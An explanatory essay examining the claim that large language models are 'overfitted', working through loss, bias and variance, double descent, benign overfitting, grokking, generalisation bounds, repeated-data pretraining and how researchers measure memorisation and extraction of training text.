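# Overfitting, Generalisation and Originality in Large Language Models

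## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it by running a learning procedure on a very large body of writing, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use it through a chat window. It can answer questions, write code and draft letters, but people disagree about how much of that ability goes beyond its training text. One widespread view is that none of it does, because the model is "overfitted" to that text. On this view, the model fails at tasks that differ from anything in the text, so its apparent intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the text.

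Versions of this view circulate among engineers, columnists and the general public. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" and "the average of the internet", and treats the idea that models just memorise their training data as a folk theory that exaggerates a real feature of the systems into a full account of them. *Yes, there's an AI hive mind, and it's making us dumber*, an opinion piece from Blaze Media, denies that models trained on finite datasets could originate anything. RapidCanvas, a software vendor, describes on its blog how it gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 a reworded version of an old riddle. In the original, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the solver has to realise that the surgeon is the mother. The new wording stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but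 both models still answered "the mother". RapidCanvas attributed R1's answer to an "overfitted" reliance on the classic version, which is a loose use of the word because the only evidence was the reply to one prompt.

Many people have an even simpler picture. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed their data. Of the respondents, 45% said that a chatbot responds to a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the accurate description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better than the rest.

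### The argument in three premises

The slogans pack several claims into a few words. *Against LLM reductionism*, a forum essay, complains that calling a model "just autocomplete" seems to imply both that it memorises by rote and that it cannot cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, and that neither follows. The claims are easier to examine as separate premises:

1. The overfitting premise: language models are overfitted to their training text.
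2. The confinement premise: a model fitted in this way cannot succeed outside its training distribution.
3. The originality premise: what comes only from within that distribution is derivative, not original.

The conclusion is that whatever a language model achieves is derivative. "Training distribution" here means the source of the training examples, described as probabilities over texts or tasks. It includes more than the training text. For example, a source that produces millions of recipes has some probability of also producing recipes that nobody has written yet, and these are within the distribution even though no model has trained on them.

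This is a reconstruction, and few authors state all three premises together. Jeremy Howard, who built one of the first language models to learn from general text before specialising, comes closest. In the March 2026 interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he first said that models cannot extrapolate outside the training distribution, then softened this to say that they can, but not well. He compares a language model to a curve fitted to points on a page, which veers off wildly beyond the last point, and says the model is the same thing in many more dimensions. He also holds a version of the originality premise. When Anthropic had its model Claude write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) without access to existing compilers' code, Howard replied that such code was in the training data many times over. In the excerpts collected in *Jeremy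 Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he calls the result "compositional creativity at most". But he adds that the distribution is so large, with so many ways to combine its parts, that nobody yet knows what the limits are.

Howard's point about the curve does not depend on overfitting, because a well-fitted curve also has a last data point. This makes the words "fitted in this way" ambiguous. They can mean "overfitted", in which case the argument depends on showing that language models are overfitted, or "fitted to a body of examples at all", in which case the overfitting premise is unnecessary. Anyone who argues from "it's overfitted" to "it can't go beyond its data" needs to say which meaning they intend.

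### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example with 27 tokens for 12 words. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write a text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

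Training requires a score for such predictions. The score is the loss, and it measures average surprise. The surprise at a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss over a text of N tokens is the mean:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the real text is "So long and thanks for all the". The model in the illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, so the surprise is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, a surprise of about 0.26. The loss over the two tokens is the average, 0.54. If the text had continued with "that" instead of "all", the surprise at that token would have been 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of the right token every time, but no predictor achieves this on fresh text, because more than one continuation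 is usually possible.

The phrase also comes from the title of a Douglas Adams novel. A model could predict "all" because it has stored that title or because "thanks for all" is ordinary English, and the loss is the same in both cases. A low loss on a passage alone is therefore poor evidence of how the model made its prediction.

The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. For each batch of text, the training procedure computes the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a very small step in that direction. The trained model consists of the final weights and the instructions for calculating with them.

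A language model has no store of documents separate from its weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in the legal analysis *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights as holding statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a format unlike that of a familiar database. They also point out that some copyrighted works can be extracted from some models word for word, or nearly so, and take this as evidence that the weights encode those works in some form. The 45% of survey respondents who imagined a database were therefore wrong about the mechanism, though a model can sometimes behave as if it had one.

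Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses instructions paired with good answers, people's preferences between rival answers, or problems whose answers a program can check. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights as pretraining, rather than adding a removable filter to a finished model. The overfitting premise refers to "training text", but when developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, the weights are shaped partly by scores on the model's own attempts, which no person wrote.

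The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, but a model can pick up a new task from examples or explanations in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and its effects last only while the material stays in the prompt. One commenter under *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* reports that Claude's failures on research problems very often came from missing context, and that its work improved as the prompt described the problem and the dead ends more fully. This is one user's experience, without a controlled comparison, but it suggests a second explanation for the collapses that Howard sees at the edge of the training data. In some of them, the model may be solving the wrong task because the prompt doesn't describe the right one.

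### Training sets, test sets and cut-off dates

Researchers find out whether a model has learned anything general by testing it on examples held back from training, called the test set. The examples used to correct the model's weights are the training set. Classical learning theory assumes that both sets are drawn at random from the same source. Shuffling a million web pages, training on 990,000 of them and measuring the loss on the other 10,000 comes close to meeting that assumption, provided that the pages are not copies of one another. The test loss then estimates how well the model will predict further pages from the same source, but not pages of other kinds. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

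Most of the scores that developers publish come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. A benchmark's questions are not a random sample from a model's training distribution, so a benchmark score is not a test loss in the classical sense. The training data may also contain the questions or their answers, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites evidence of contamination in leading commercial models, which could restore deleted MMLU answer options far more often than expected by chance.

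A model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which no text was meant to enter the training data, offers some protection, but only against copying. The weights should not contain a stored answer to a question first written after that date. However, an exam question written next June can have entirely new wording and still be of a familiar type. Lin notes that the cut-off applies only to the weights, because a chat product can search for newer documents and place them in the prompt. A researcher who relies on the cut-off has to turn search off, or at least record its use.

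### How the premises come apart

Each of the three premises can be true or false regardless of the others, although they read as if each leads to the next. Two small invented cases show this independence for overfitting and confinement.

Overfitting, in its exact sense, concerns how a model performs on new examples from the same source as its data, so a model can fail on other examples without being overfitted. For example, a straight line fitted to the heights of ten thousand children aged two to ten might start at 87 cm at age two and rise by 6 cm a year. The line has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the individual variation among the children, and it predicts the heights of other children of those ages about as well as those it was fitted to. It is not overfitted, but it predicts a height of 3.15 metres for a forty-year-old.

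A program trained on a book of two-digit additions with a few misprinted answers might learn the rule for carrying and also memorise every misprint. It would get those sums wrong whenever they came up again, so it would do worse on fresh two-digit sums than a program that had learned only the rule. It would therefore be overfitted by the exact definition. But it would get five-digit sums right, because the book contained none and so gave it no misprints to repeat. An overfitted learner can therefore succeed outside its training distribution. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models ever resemble this program.

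One experiment comes fairly close, although it concerns memorisation rather than overfitting. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model first memorised bare associations, then received one further pass of training on just 50 of them, with a single prompt that expressed the relation in words. It then answered with an accuracy of 0.76 on facts left out of that second phase, so it had built a more general ability on what it had memorised. This falls well short of success on an unfamiliar kind of task, but it counts against treating memorisation and an inability to generalise as the same finding.

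Originality is a separate question from overfitting and reach. The adding program's five-digit answers lie outside its training distribution, yet hardly anyone would call them original, since the rule came from the book. Reach is therefore not enough for originality, and some writers deny originality to AI without appealing to overfitting. Legal 500's *Who Is The Creator?* (2026) argues that every output of generative AI is human-made because people supplied the languages, the knowledge, the examples and the purposes, and it says explicitly that it is not claiming AI copies and pastes. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins grants that computers working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can make discoveries that people have not made and perhaps could not make. He does not count these as genuine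 scientific discoveries, because a model takes no part in the community of scientists that invents language for unforeseen problems. This objection would apply even to a perfectly fitted model with excellent reach.

Conversely, someone could accept that models are both overfitted and confined and still find their work original. Howard reports that Piotr Woźniak, a developer of memory software, believes creativity consists in putting remembered things together in interesting ways. Howard adds that language models are rather good at that. *Why greatness cannot be interpolated* calls the creativity of these models "highly derivative" in one section, but it also contrasts being derivative with being inspired. This contrast implies that learning from other people's work is not enough to make one's own work derivative, so the originality premise needs some account of what is.

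Each premise needs different evidence. Testing the overfitting premise means comparing the model's error on its training text with its error on fresh text from the same source throughout training, to see whether the error on fresh text starts to rise. Testing the confinement premise requires tasks that differ from the training data in a stated way. The altered riddle is evidence about this premise, despite the vendor's choice of word. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) is also relevant, and found that every model tested performed worse as relevant earlier examples became scarcer. This result supports the claim that models do worse outside their training data more readily than it supports the confinement premise, which is that they cannot succeed there. No test score can establish the originality premise by itself, because its defenders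 and critics can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether to call it original. That premise has to be assessed by argument about the concept of originality, checked against how people already judge human work that builds on the work of others.

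## What overfitting is

The two errors that a test of the overfitting premise compares are both averages of a loss, which for a language model is the surprise at each token. For a curve fitted to measurements, the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted value and the measured one. If a learning procedure turns n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) into a rule h, then:

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

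expected error = the average of loss(h(x), y) over fresh pairs (x, y) from the training distribution

generalisation gap = expected error − training error

Nobody knows the distribution exactly for a real task, so the test error has to stand in for the expected error.

A learner overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample so closely that its expected error on new examples is higher than it would be for a simpler rule fitted to the same data, or than it was for the same model earlier in training. A wide gap between training and test error is therefore not enough to show overfitting. Suppose that during training a model's training error falls from 20% to zero while its test error falls from 22% to 11%. The gap widens from 2 points to 11, but the extra training has not caused overfitting, because the model has become better on new examples.

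### Four noisy readings

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and an instrument gives four slightly inaccurate readings: (0, 0), (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8) and (3, 3.1). A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients, so exactly one cubic passes through all four points: y = 0.217x³ − 0.95x² + 1.933x. The least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error, is y = 0.99x + 0.04, and it misses every point by a little.

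The expected errors below are for new readings that are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 3 and are, on average, as inaccurate as the original four.

| | Cubic | Least-squares line | True rule, y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 2.5 | 2.28 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction at x = 6 | 24.2 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Training error | 0 | 0.0218 | 0.0225 |
| Expected error | 0.0548 | 0.0232 | 0.0225 |

The cubic fits the training data perfectly, but its expected error is more than twice the line's, so it is overfitted. The line also has a slightly lower training error than the true rule, which means it has fitted some of the noise too, but too little to matter.

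The prediction of 24.2 comes from the same inaccuracies, greatly magnified. At x = 6 the cubic's value is −10 times the first reading, plus 36 times the second, minus 45 times the third, plus 20 times the fourth. The errors in the readings were 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, and these weights combine them into an error of 18.2 in the prediction.

### Bias and variance

The usual account of why this happens imagines repeating the whole exercise many times, with four new readings and a new fitted curve each time. At any given x, the squared error on a fresh reading, averaged over all the repetitions, splits into three parts:

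expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the variance of the readings themselves, which no rule can remove. The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. The variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their own average. (This bias is a different thing from inductive bias, a learner's preference among rules that fit equally well.)

In the example, the cubic and the line both have zero bias, because the truth is a straight line and both families of curves include it. But the cubic has a higher variance. At x = 2.5 its variance is 1.08 times the noise, compared with 0.45 times for the line. At x = 6 it is 3,821 times the noise, compared with 4.3 times for the line. Ignoring x and always predicting the average reading has a variance of only 0.25 times the noise, but at x = 2.5 the predictions are on average one unit too low. This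 is underfitting, where the rule is too rigid to follow the real pattern.

As a family of rules becomes more flexible, bias tends to fall and variance to rise, so expected error follows a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's warning that a rule with no training error is overfitted and will usually do badly on new data.

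Statistical learning theory supports this intuition mathematically. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that the theory's central theorem concerns capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a family of rules can fit any possible sample. If the capacity is finite, with enough data the training error of every rule in the family is probably close to its expected error. If the capacity is infinite, there is no such guarantee. Capacity differs from the number of adjustable parameters. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) have infinite capacity with only one parameter, α, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match almost anything.

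### A good fit that fails elsewhere

A straight line can be fitted to the curve y = sin x, with no noise, between x = 0 and x = 0.5. The least-squares line is about y = 0.963x + 0.004, and it stays within 0.01 of the curve over that range. New points from the range fit as well as the training points, so there is no overfitting. But at x = 3, well outside the range, the line predicts about 2.9, while the true value is 0.14.

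The usual remedies for overfitting don't help here. More data from the same range would barely change the line, and there is no noise to smooth away. A better fit inside the range doesn't solve the problem either. The cubic y = x − x³/6 stays within 0.0003 of the sine curve between 0 and 0.5, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5.

Overfitting and failure outside the training range are therefore different faults, and fixing overfitting does not ensure accurate predictions outside that range. In the example of the four noisy readings, replacing the cubic with a line corrected the predictions at both 2.5 and 6. But the line was right at 6 only because the true relation stays straight that far out, which the four readings could not establish.

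### Networks that can memorise random labels

The textbook warning about zero training error worked well for small models, but experiments on neural networks undermined it as a general rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. One network, a small version of Inception with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy both times. On test images it scored 89.05% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would achieve.

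The network fitted random labels, which contain no pattern to learn, so it was able to memorise the whole training set. When the labels were real, the same network classified most new pictures correctly. So a model's capacity to memorise its data doesn't show that it has overfitted. Capacity alone also can't explain overfitting, because it was the same in both runs and only the labels changed.

Explicit regularisation means taking standard precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. When they switched both precautions off, test accuracy fell only to 85.75%. With precautions in place, their larger networks could still fit random labels very closely.

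### Double descent

If a model can have zero training error and still predict well, the U-shaped curve must be incomplete. Belkin and colleagues extended it by testing models larger than an exact fit requires. In one experiment they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple network whose number of adjustable features they could vary. Test error followed the U until the network had 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training example, at which point it had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again, ending below the lowest point of the original U. They called the whole pattern double descent.

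The four noisy readings help to explain the peak. A cubic through four points is exactly at the threshold because only one cubic fits, and it has to bend to follow the noise. With many more coefficients, infinitely many curves fit exactly, and the learning procedure can find a smoother one. The blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. The fitted curve passes through every training point and still follows the true curve quite closely.

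Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern deep networks. They also found it during the training of a single network, where test error fell, rose and fell again as the number of passes through the data grew. Extra data can therefore do harm. If a model has more than enough parameters to fit its examples, adding examples can bring it back towards the threshold, where predictions are worst. The journal version, *Deep double descent*, reports conditions in which even quadrupling the training set hurt test performance.

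*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that the double descent peak does not always appear, and that wrong labels strengthen it. Regularisation, such as stopping training early, weakens it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests regularisation as a possible reason. Another likely reason is that many language models are not large relative to their data. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had at least 37 training tokens for every weight. Double descent is therefore weak evidence for any claim about language models in particular, and whether they have a large generalisation gap must be tested separately.

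### Benign overfitting and grokking

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly but still has low error on fresh data. The name is awkward because, by the definition above, a model whose expected error is still low has not overfitted, so Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer another term.

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule disagrees with 10% of fresh labels. A model that has fitted every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its expected error is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it had. The fit is benign when the expected error stays close to that unavoidable 10%.

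Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis that splits the fitted function into a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part is responsible for prediction, while the spikes fit the noisy training points and hardly affect predictions elsewhere. This requires a model with far more freedom than it needs to fit the real pattern, and a learning procedure that favours smooth solutions. Even then, fitting noise can make predictions considerably worse. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards the level of guessing.

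In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly while doing badly on the test set, and then, after much more training, its test performance improves. Researchers first reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic datasets, such as a table of sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, with some entries held back for testing. A researcher who stopped at the perfect training score would have correctly found that the network had memorised its examples and had a large gap between training and test performance, but would have missed that further training could narrow the gap.

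*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) links grokking to double descent by estimating how many parameters a network effectively uses, separately for training and test inputs. As networks grow past the size at which they can fit the training data exactly, the estimate keeps rising for training inputs but falls for test inputs. In the grokking experiments, the two estimates also diverged as test performance improved. One would expect this if a network can behave in a complicated way on the examples it has memorised and more simply elsewhere.

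### Whether the older theory already covered this

Many researchers took these findings as a sign that the theory of generalisation needed rebuilding. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it did not, because much simpler models behave the same way and decades-old mathematics describes them.

His main example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

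total loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty discourages high powers but still allows them. The fitted curve is close to a straight line when the data lie on one, but the polynomial can also use its high powers to fit pure noise. This shows that benign overfitting can occur without a neural network. Wilson also calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, because such a model can have both low bias and low variance. He adds that physicists had described double descent by 1989, and that later work has found grokking in linear models.

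The older mathematics he has in mind includes this bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a loss between 0 and 1:

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P(h) is a weight given to each possible rule before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights can favour rules that fit in a smaller file. The bound then depends on how far the trained model can be compressed, whatever the size of the family it came from.

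With 50,000 training examples, this bound puts the expected error of a model that compresses to 10,000 bits at most about 26 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. But recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a model that has memorised them cannot be compressed that far. Its bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound therefore separates the two cases that capacity could not. Real results can be tighter than this example. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

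Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds exist, but object to treating them as a full explanation. A bound is tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights. Which rules count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them, and a different encoding can make a short rule long. They argue that calling the biases of neural networks "simplicity" obscures the lack of an explanation for why those biases should suit real images or text.

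Their objection seems right about the explanation, but it doesn't refute Wilson's narrower claim that an exact fit with good predictions contradicts no theorem. Both sides also reject the inference that a model is overfitted because it fits its training data perfectly. Neither side's argument shows that a straight line fitted to part of the sine curve will predict well elsewhere. The bound assumes that fresh examples come from the same source as the training examples. A straight line takes very few bits to store, so with enough points between 0 and 0.5, the bound would guarantee that the line predicts well on that range, but it would not apply at x = 3.

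## Whether language models are overfitted, and how much they memorise

The usual way of pretraining makes overfitting unlikely, because most of the text goes through the model only once.

Training computes the loss on each batch of text before updating the weights on that batch. If the text is new to the model, this training loss is also a test loss. A falling training loss during a single pass over the data therefore means that the model is getting better at predicting new text, provided that later batches do not repeat earlier ones.

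The finished model may still do slightly better on text it has trained on than on new text. Each batch moved the weights only a very small step, and many thousands of later steps have moved them since. Whatever advantage remains is the generalisation gap. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split a model's expected loss into three parts:

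expected loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap

The irreducible error is the noise in the text, and the approximation gap is how far the model's training loss exceeds this error. Finzi and colleagues report that when developers make few passes over the data, the generalisation gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts. Most of such a model's avoidable error therefore comes from fitting its training text too loosely, which is closer to underfitting than to overfitting.

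Membership inference tests for the same gap one passage at a time. A tester picks a cut-off loss and guesses that any passage scoring below it was in the training data. These guesses would be accurate if training had greatly lowered the loss on each passage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the accuracy of such guesses. It predicts that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance when a model has a hundred or more training tokens per weight. They checked the formula on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, so for the largest models the prediction is an extrapolation. In these checks, the scores were within three points of the prediction where guessing was predicted to be very easy or very hard, but up to nine points lower in between.

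### What happens when the data is repeated

Developers have a growing reason to train on the same text more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. The best-known early study of repetition, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as fresh data. The benefit of further passes shrank quickly, according to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

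Kim and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with 300 million weights on the same 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards. The training loss kept falling, but after enough passes the loss on held-out text began to rise, which is overfitting in the exact sense. Larger models also overfitted. Even when they tuned the number of passes separately for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

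These results conflict with the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, in which extra passes always lower the loss. Kim and colleagues point out that the earlier team knew of this discrepancy and left out most of the runs that overfitted. The formula is therefore not evidence that repetition is always harmless.

Tuning weight decay, which penalises large weights, avoided most of the harm. Its common default strength is 0.1, but the best setting for the largest model was 3.2. With weight decay tuned for each model size, the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion weights, or seven weights for every training token, so having far more weights than data was not enough to cause overfitting.

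Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. For large groups, the best results came from models trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which probably made each of them more overfitted. The bias-variance account suggests that this works because some of the errors that come from fitting accidents of the training data differ from model to model, so averaging partly cancels them. Kim and colleagues instead propose that each model learns different useful features of the text.

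In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that batch size also matters. She trained models on a pool of one billion tokens and recorded how many passes gave the lowest loss on held-out text.

| Training method | Best number of passes, 1.5 billion weights | Best number of passes, 153 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning the batch size | 8 | 40 |
| Tuned batch size | 20 | 112 |
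| Further changes suited to repetition | 32 | 240 |

Small batches give noisier estimates of how to adjust the weights, and Min suggests that this noise makes it harder for a model to fit random quirks of its training data. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a lower training loss but a higher loss on held-out text with batches of 512 sequences than with batches of 64. Further changes included reshuffling the documents into new sequences for every pass, so that the model was never trained on exactly the same sequence twice.

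The number of passes at which a language model becomes overfitted therefore depends on its size and the training method. Developers can monitor the held-out loss and keep the version with the lowest loss. These experiments used at most 1.5 billion weights and 3 billion tokens, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial models. But they show that overfitting results from how a model is trained and is not inherent to language models.

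### What the generalisation bounds guarantee

A measured gap depends on the choice of test text. The bounds in the previous section instead offer a mathematical guarantee based on how far a model can be compressed. They are hard to apply to language because they require independent examples, and the tokens within a document depend on one another. Whole documents can be independent, but Finzi and colleagues note that modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

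*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees that pretrained language models would do better than random guessing on unseen text. The guarantees applied only to highly compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated tokens instead of documents as data points. This produced guarantees for usable models with up to 70 billion weights, each rounded to between two and four bits.

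The resulting guarantee is narrower, because it covers only new draws of the next token after contexts in the training text. If that text contains "So long and thanks for all", the bound covers how well the model predicts a new draw after "So long and thanks for", which might be "your". It does not cover contexts that were absent from the training text, as most long prompts are. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow the same context, so a model could not do well on new draws merely by storing the tokens it saw.

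Finzi and colleagues tightened this kind of bound. In simplified form, theirs is:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounding cost is the extra loss from storing the weights less precisely. C is approximately (weights per training token) × (bits stored per weight) × ln 2. The bound applies to a version of the model with rounded weights and a little random guessing mixed into its predictions.

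For a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight, rounded to three bits per weight, the added terms come to about 1.8. The training loss is about 2, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The bound therefore rules out a model that has learned nothing general about its training contexts, but it still allows an expected loss almost twice the training loss. With 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens and the other values unchanged, the added terms would shrink to about 0.16. That figure is only illustrative, because a model trained on so much text might lose more accuracy when its weights are rounded.

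Other recent guarantees are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the small model GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The main evidence for a small generalisation gap is still the measured loss. Like the bounds in the previous section, none of these guarantees covers text from a different source.

### Where overfitting does occur

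Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and it reverses pretraining's high ratio of tokens to weights. A model with 8 billion weights that is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens has almost 1,900 training tokens per weight. If a company then fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, there are 1,600 weights per token, and the company may go through the examples several times. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) remark in *Learned or Memorized?* that researchers typically associate memorisation with overfitting at this stage. The ratio alone does not prove that a model has overfitted, but it makes testing on held-out examples essential.

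Performance can also drop after fine-tuning because the model was fine-tuned on a different kind of text, which is not evidence of overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker guarantees for the chat versions of Meta's LLaMA models than for the versions without dialogue training. Dialogue training had made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

Duplicated passages are another cause. If a page appears 500 times in a training set, the model trains on it 500 times in a single pass through the set. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), reports that removing duplicates improves generalisation and makes models repeat less of their training text word for word. Removing exact copies does not prevent all memorisation, because models can also piece a passage together from several partly overlapping versions. Duplicates can also hide overfitting if copies of the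 same page are in both the training and test sets.

Pretraining therefore does not generally overfit language models, though a particular fine-tuned model, or one trained with too many passes over its data, may be overfitted. Outsiders often cannot check a commercial model directly because, as Djiré and colleagues note, publications frequently leave out key information about the training data.

### Why memorisation is a different thing

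Memorisation is what a model has stored about particular examples, whether or not its predictions on new text are worse as a result. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured both memorisation and overfitting using an invented language. The language had 60 tokens in six categories and a grammar that allows two million strings of six tokens. They measured each model's surprisal in bits (base-2 logarithms).

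A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens equal probability, so its surprisal on a string is 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular strings has a surprisal of log₂ 2,000,000, or 20.93 bits. If a model's surprisal on the training strings falls below 20.93 bits, it must have memorised something about them. If its surprisal on held-out strings starts to rise, it is overfitting.

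Wang and colleagues compared three models. Early in training, surprisal on training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. The smallest model stayed close to that level for a million steps. In the two larger models, surprisal fell below that level on training strings while it rose on held-out strings, most strongly in the largest model.

Memorisation had to cause overfitting in this language because every grammatical string was equally likely. Any extra probability that a model gave to the training strings had to come from other strings that were just as likely to appear in a fresh sample. Ordinary text, however, repeats famous quotations, prayers and software licences, so a model can memorise some of it without overfitting. For example, a model that has memorised a standard licence will predict fresh web pages better, since some of them contain that licence.

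Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against Morris and colleagues, who concluded that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. The two results may be compatible. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, and found that loss on new text improved only once the dataset was too large to memorise. Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. A model trained for long enough on a dataset small enough to memorise could learn general patterns first and lose them later.

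### Measuring what a model has memorised

A passage is extractable if some prompt makes the model reproduce it. A common test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the result can vary between tries. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore define a passage as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model has a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once in n tries. For example, if a single try has a 1% chance of success, 69 tries give a 50% chance of at least one success.

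A model can also produce the right words without having memorised them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model asked to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times. They also trained models on carefully deduplicated text. As the training set grew, the share of training passages the models could complete fell until it almost exactly matched the share for unseen passages. At that point, memorisation was no longer needed to explain the successes. Measurements of extraction therefore need a comparison with unseen text.

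Counterfactual memorisation builds in that kind of comparison. It measures how much difference one training example makes to a model's performance on that same example:

counterfactual memorisation of x = average score on x after training with x − average score on x after training without x

Suppose that only one web page gives a plumber's phone number. If models trained with that page complete the number correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it never do, the counterfactual memorisation is 0.9. A famous line that appears on thousands of pages would have a counterfactual memorisation close to zero, even though it is easily extractable, because removing one page would hardly change how well models reproduce it.

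Researchers have extracted a good deal of training text from language models. Luo and colleagues review early work that recovered hundreds of word-for-word sequences, including rare and sensitive material. Later studies found that some models with public weights could reproduce certain copyrighted books almost completely. Others extracted large parts of copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from commercial systems with safeguards. Passages are easier to extract from larger models and when they appear more often in the training data.

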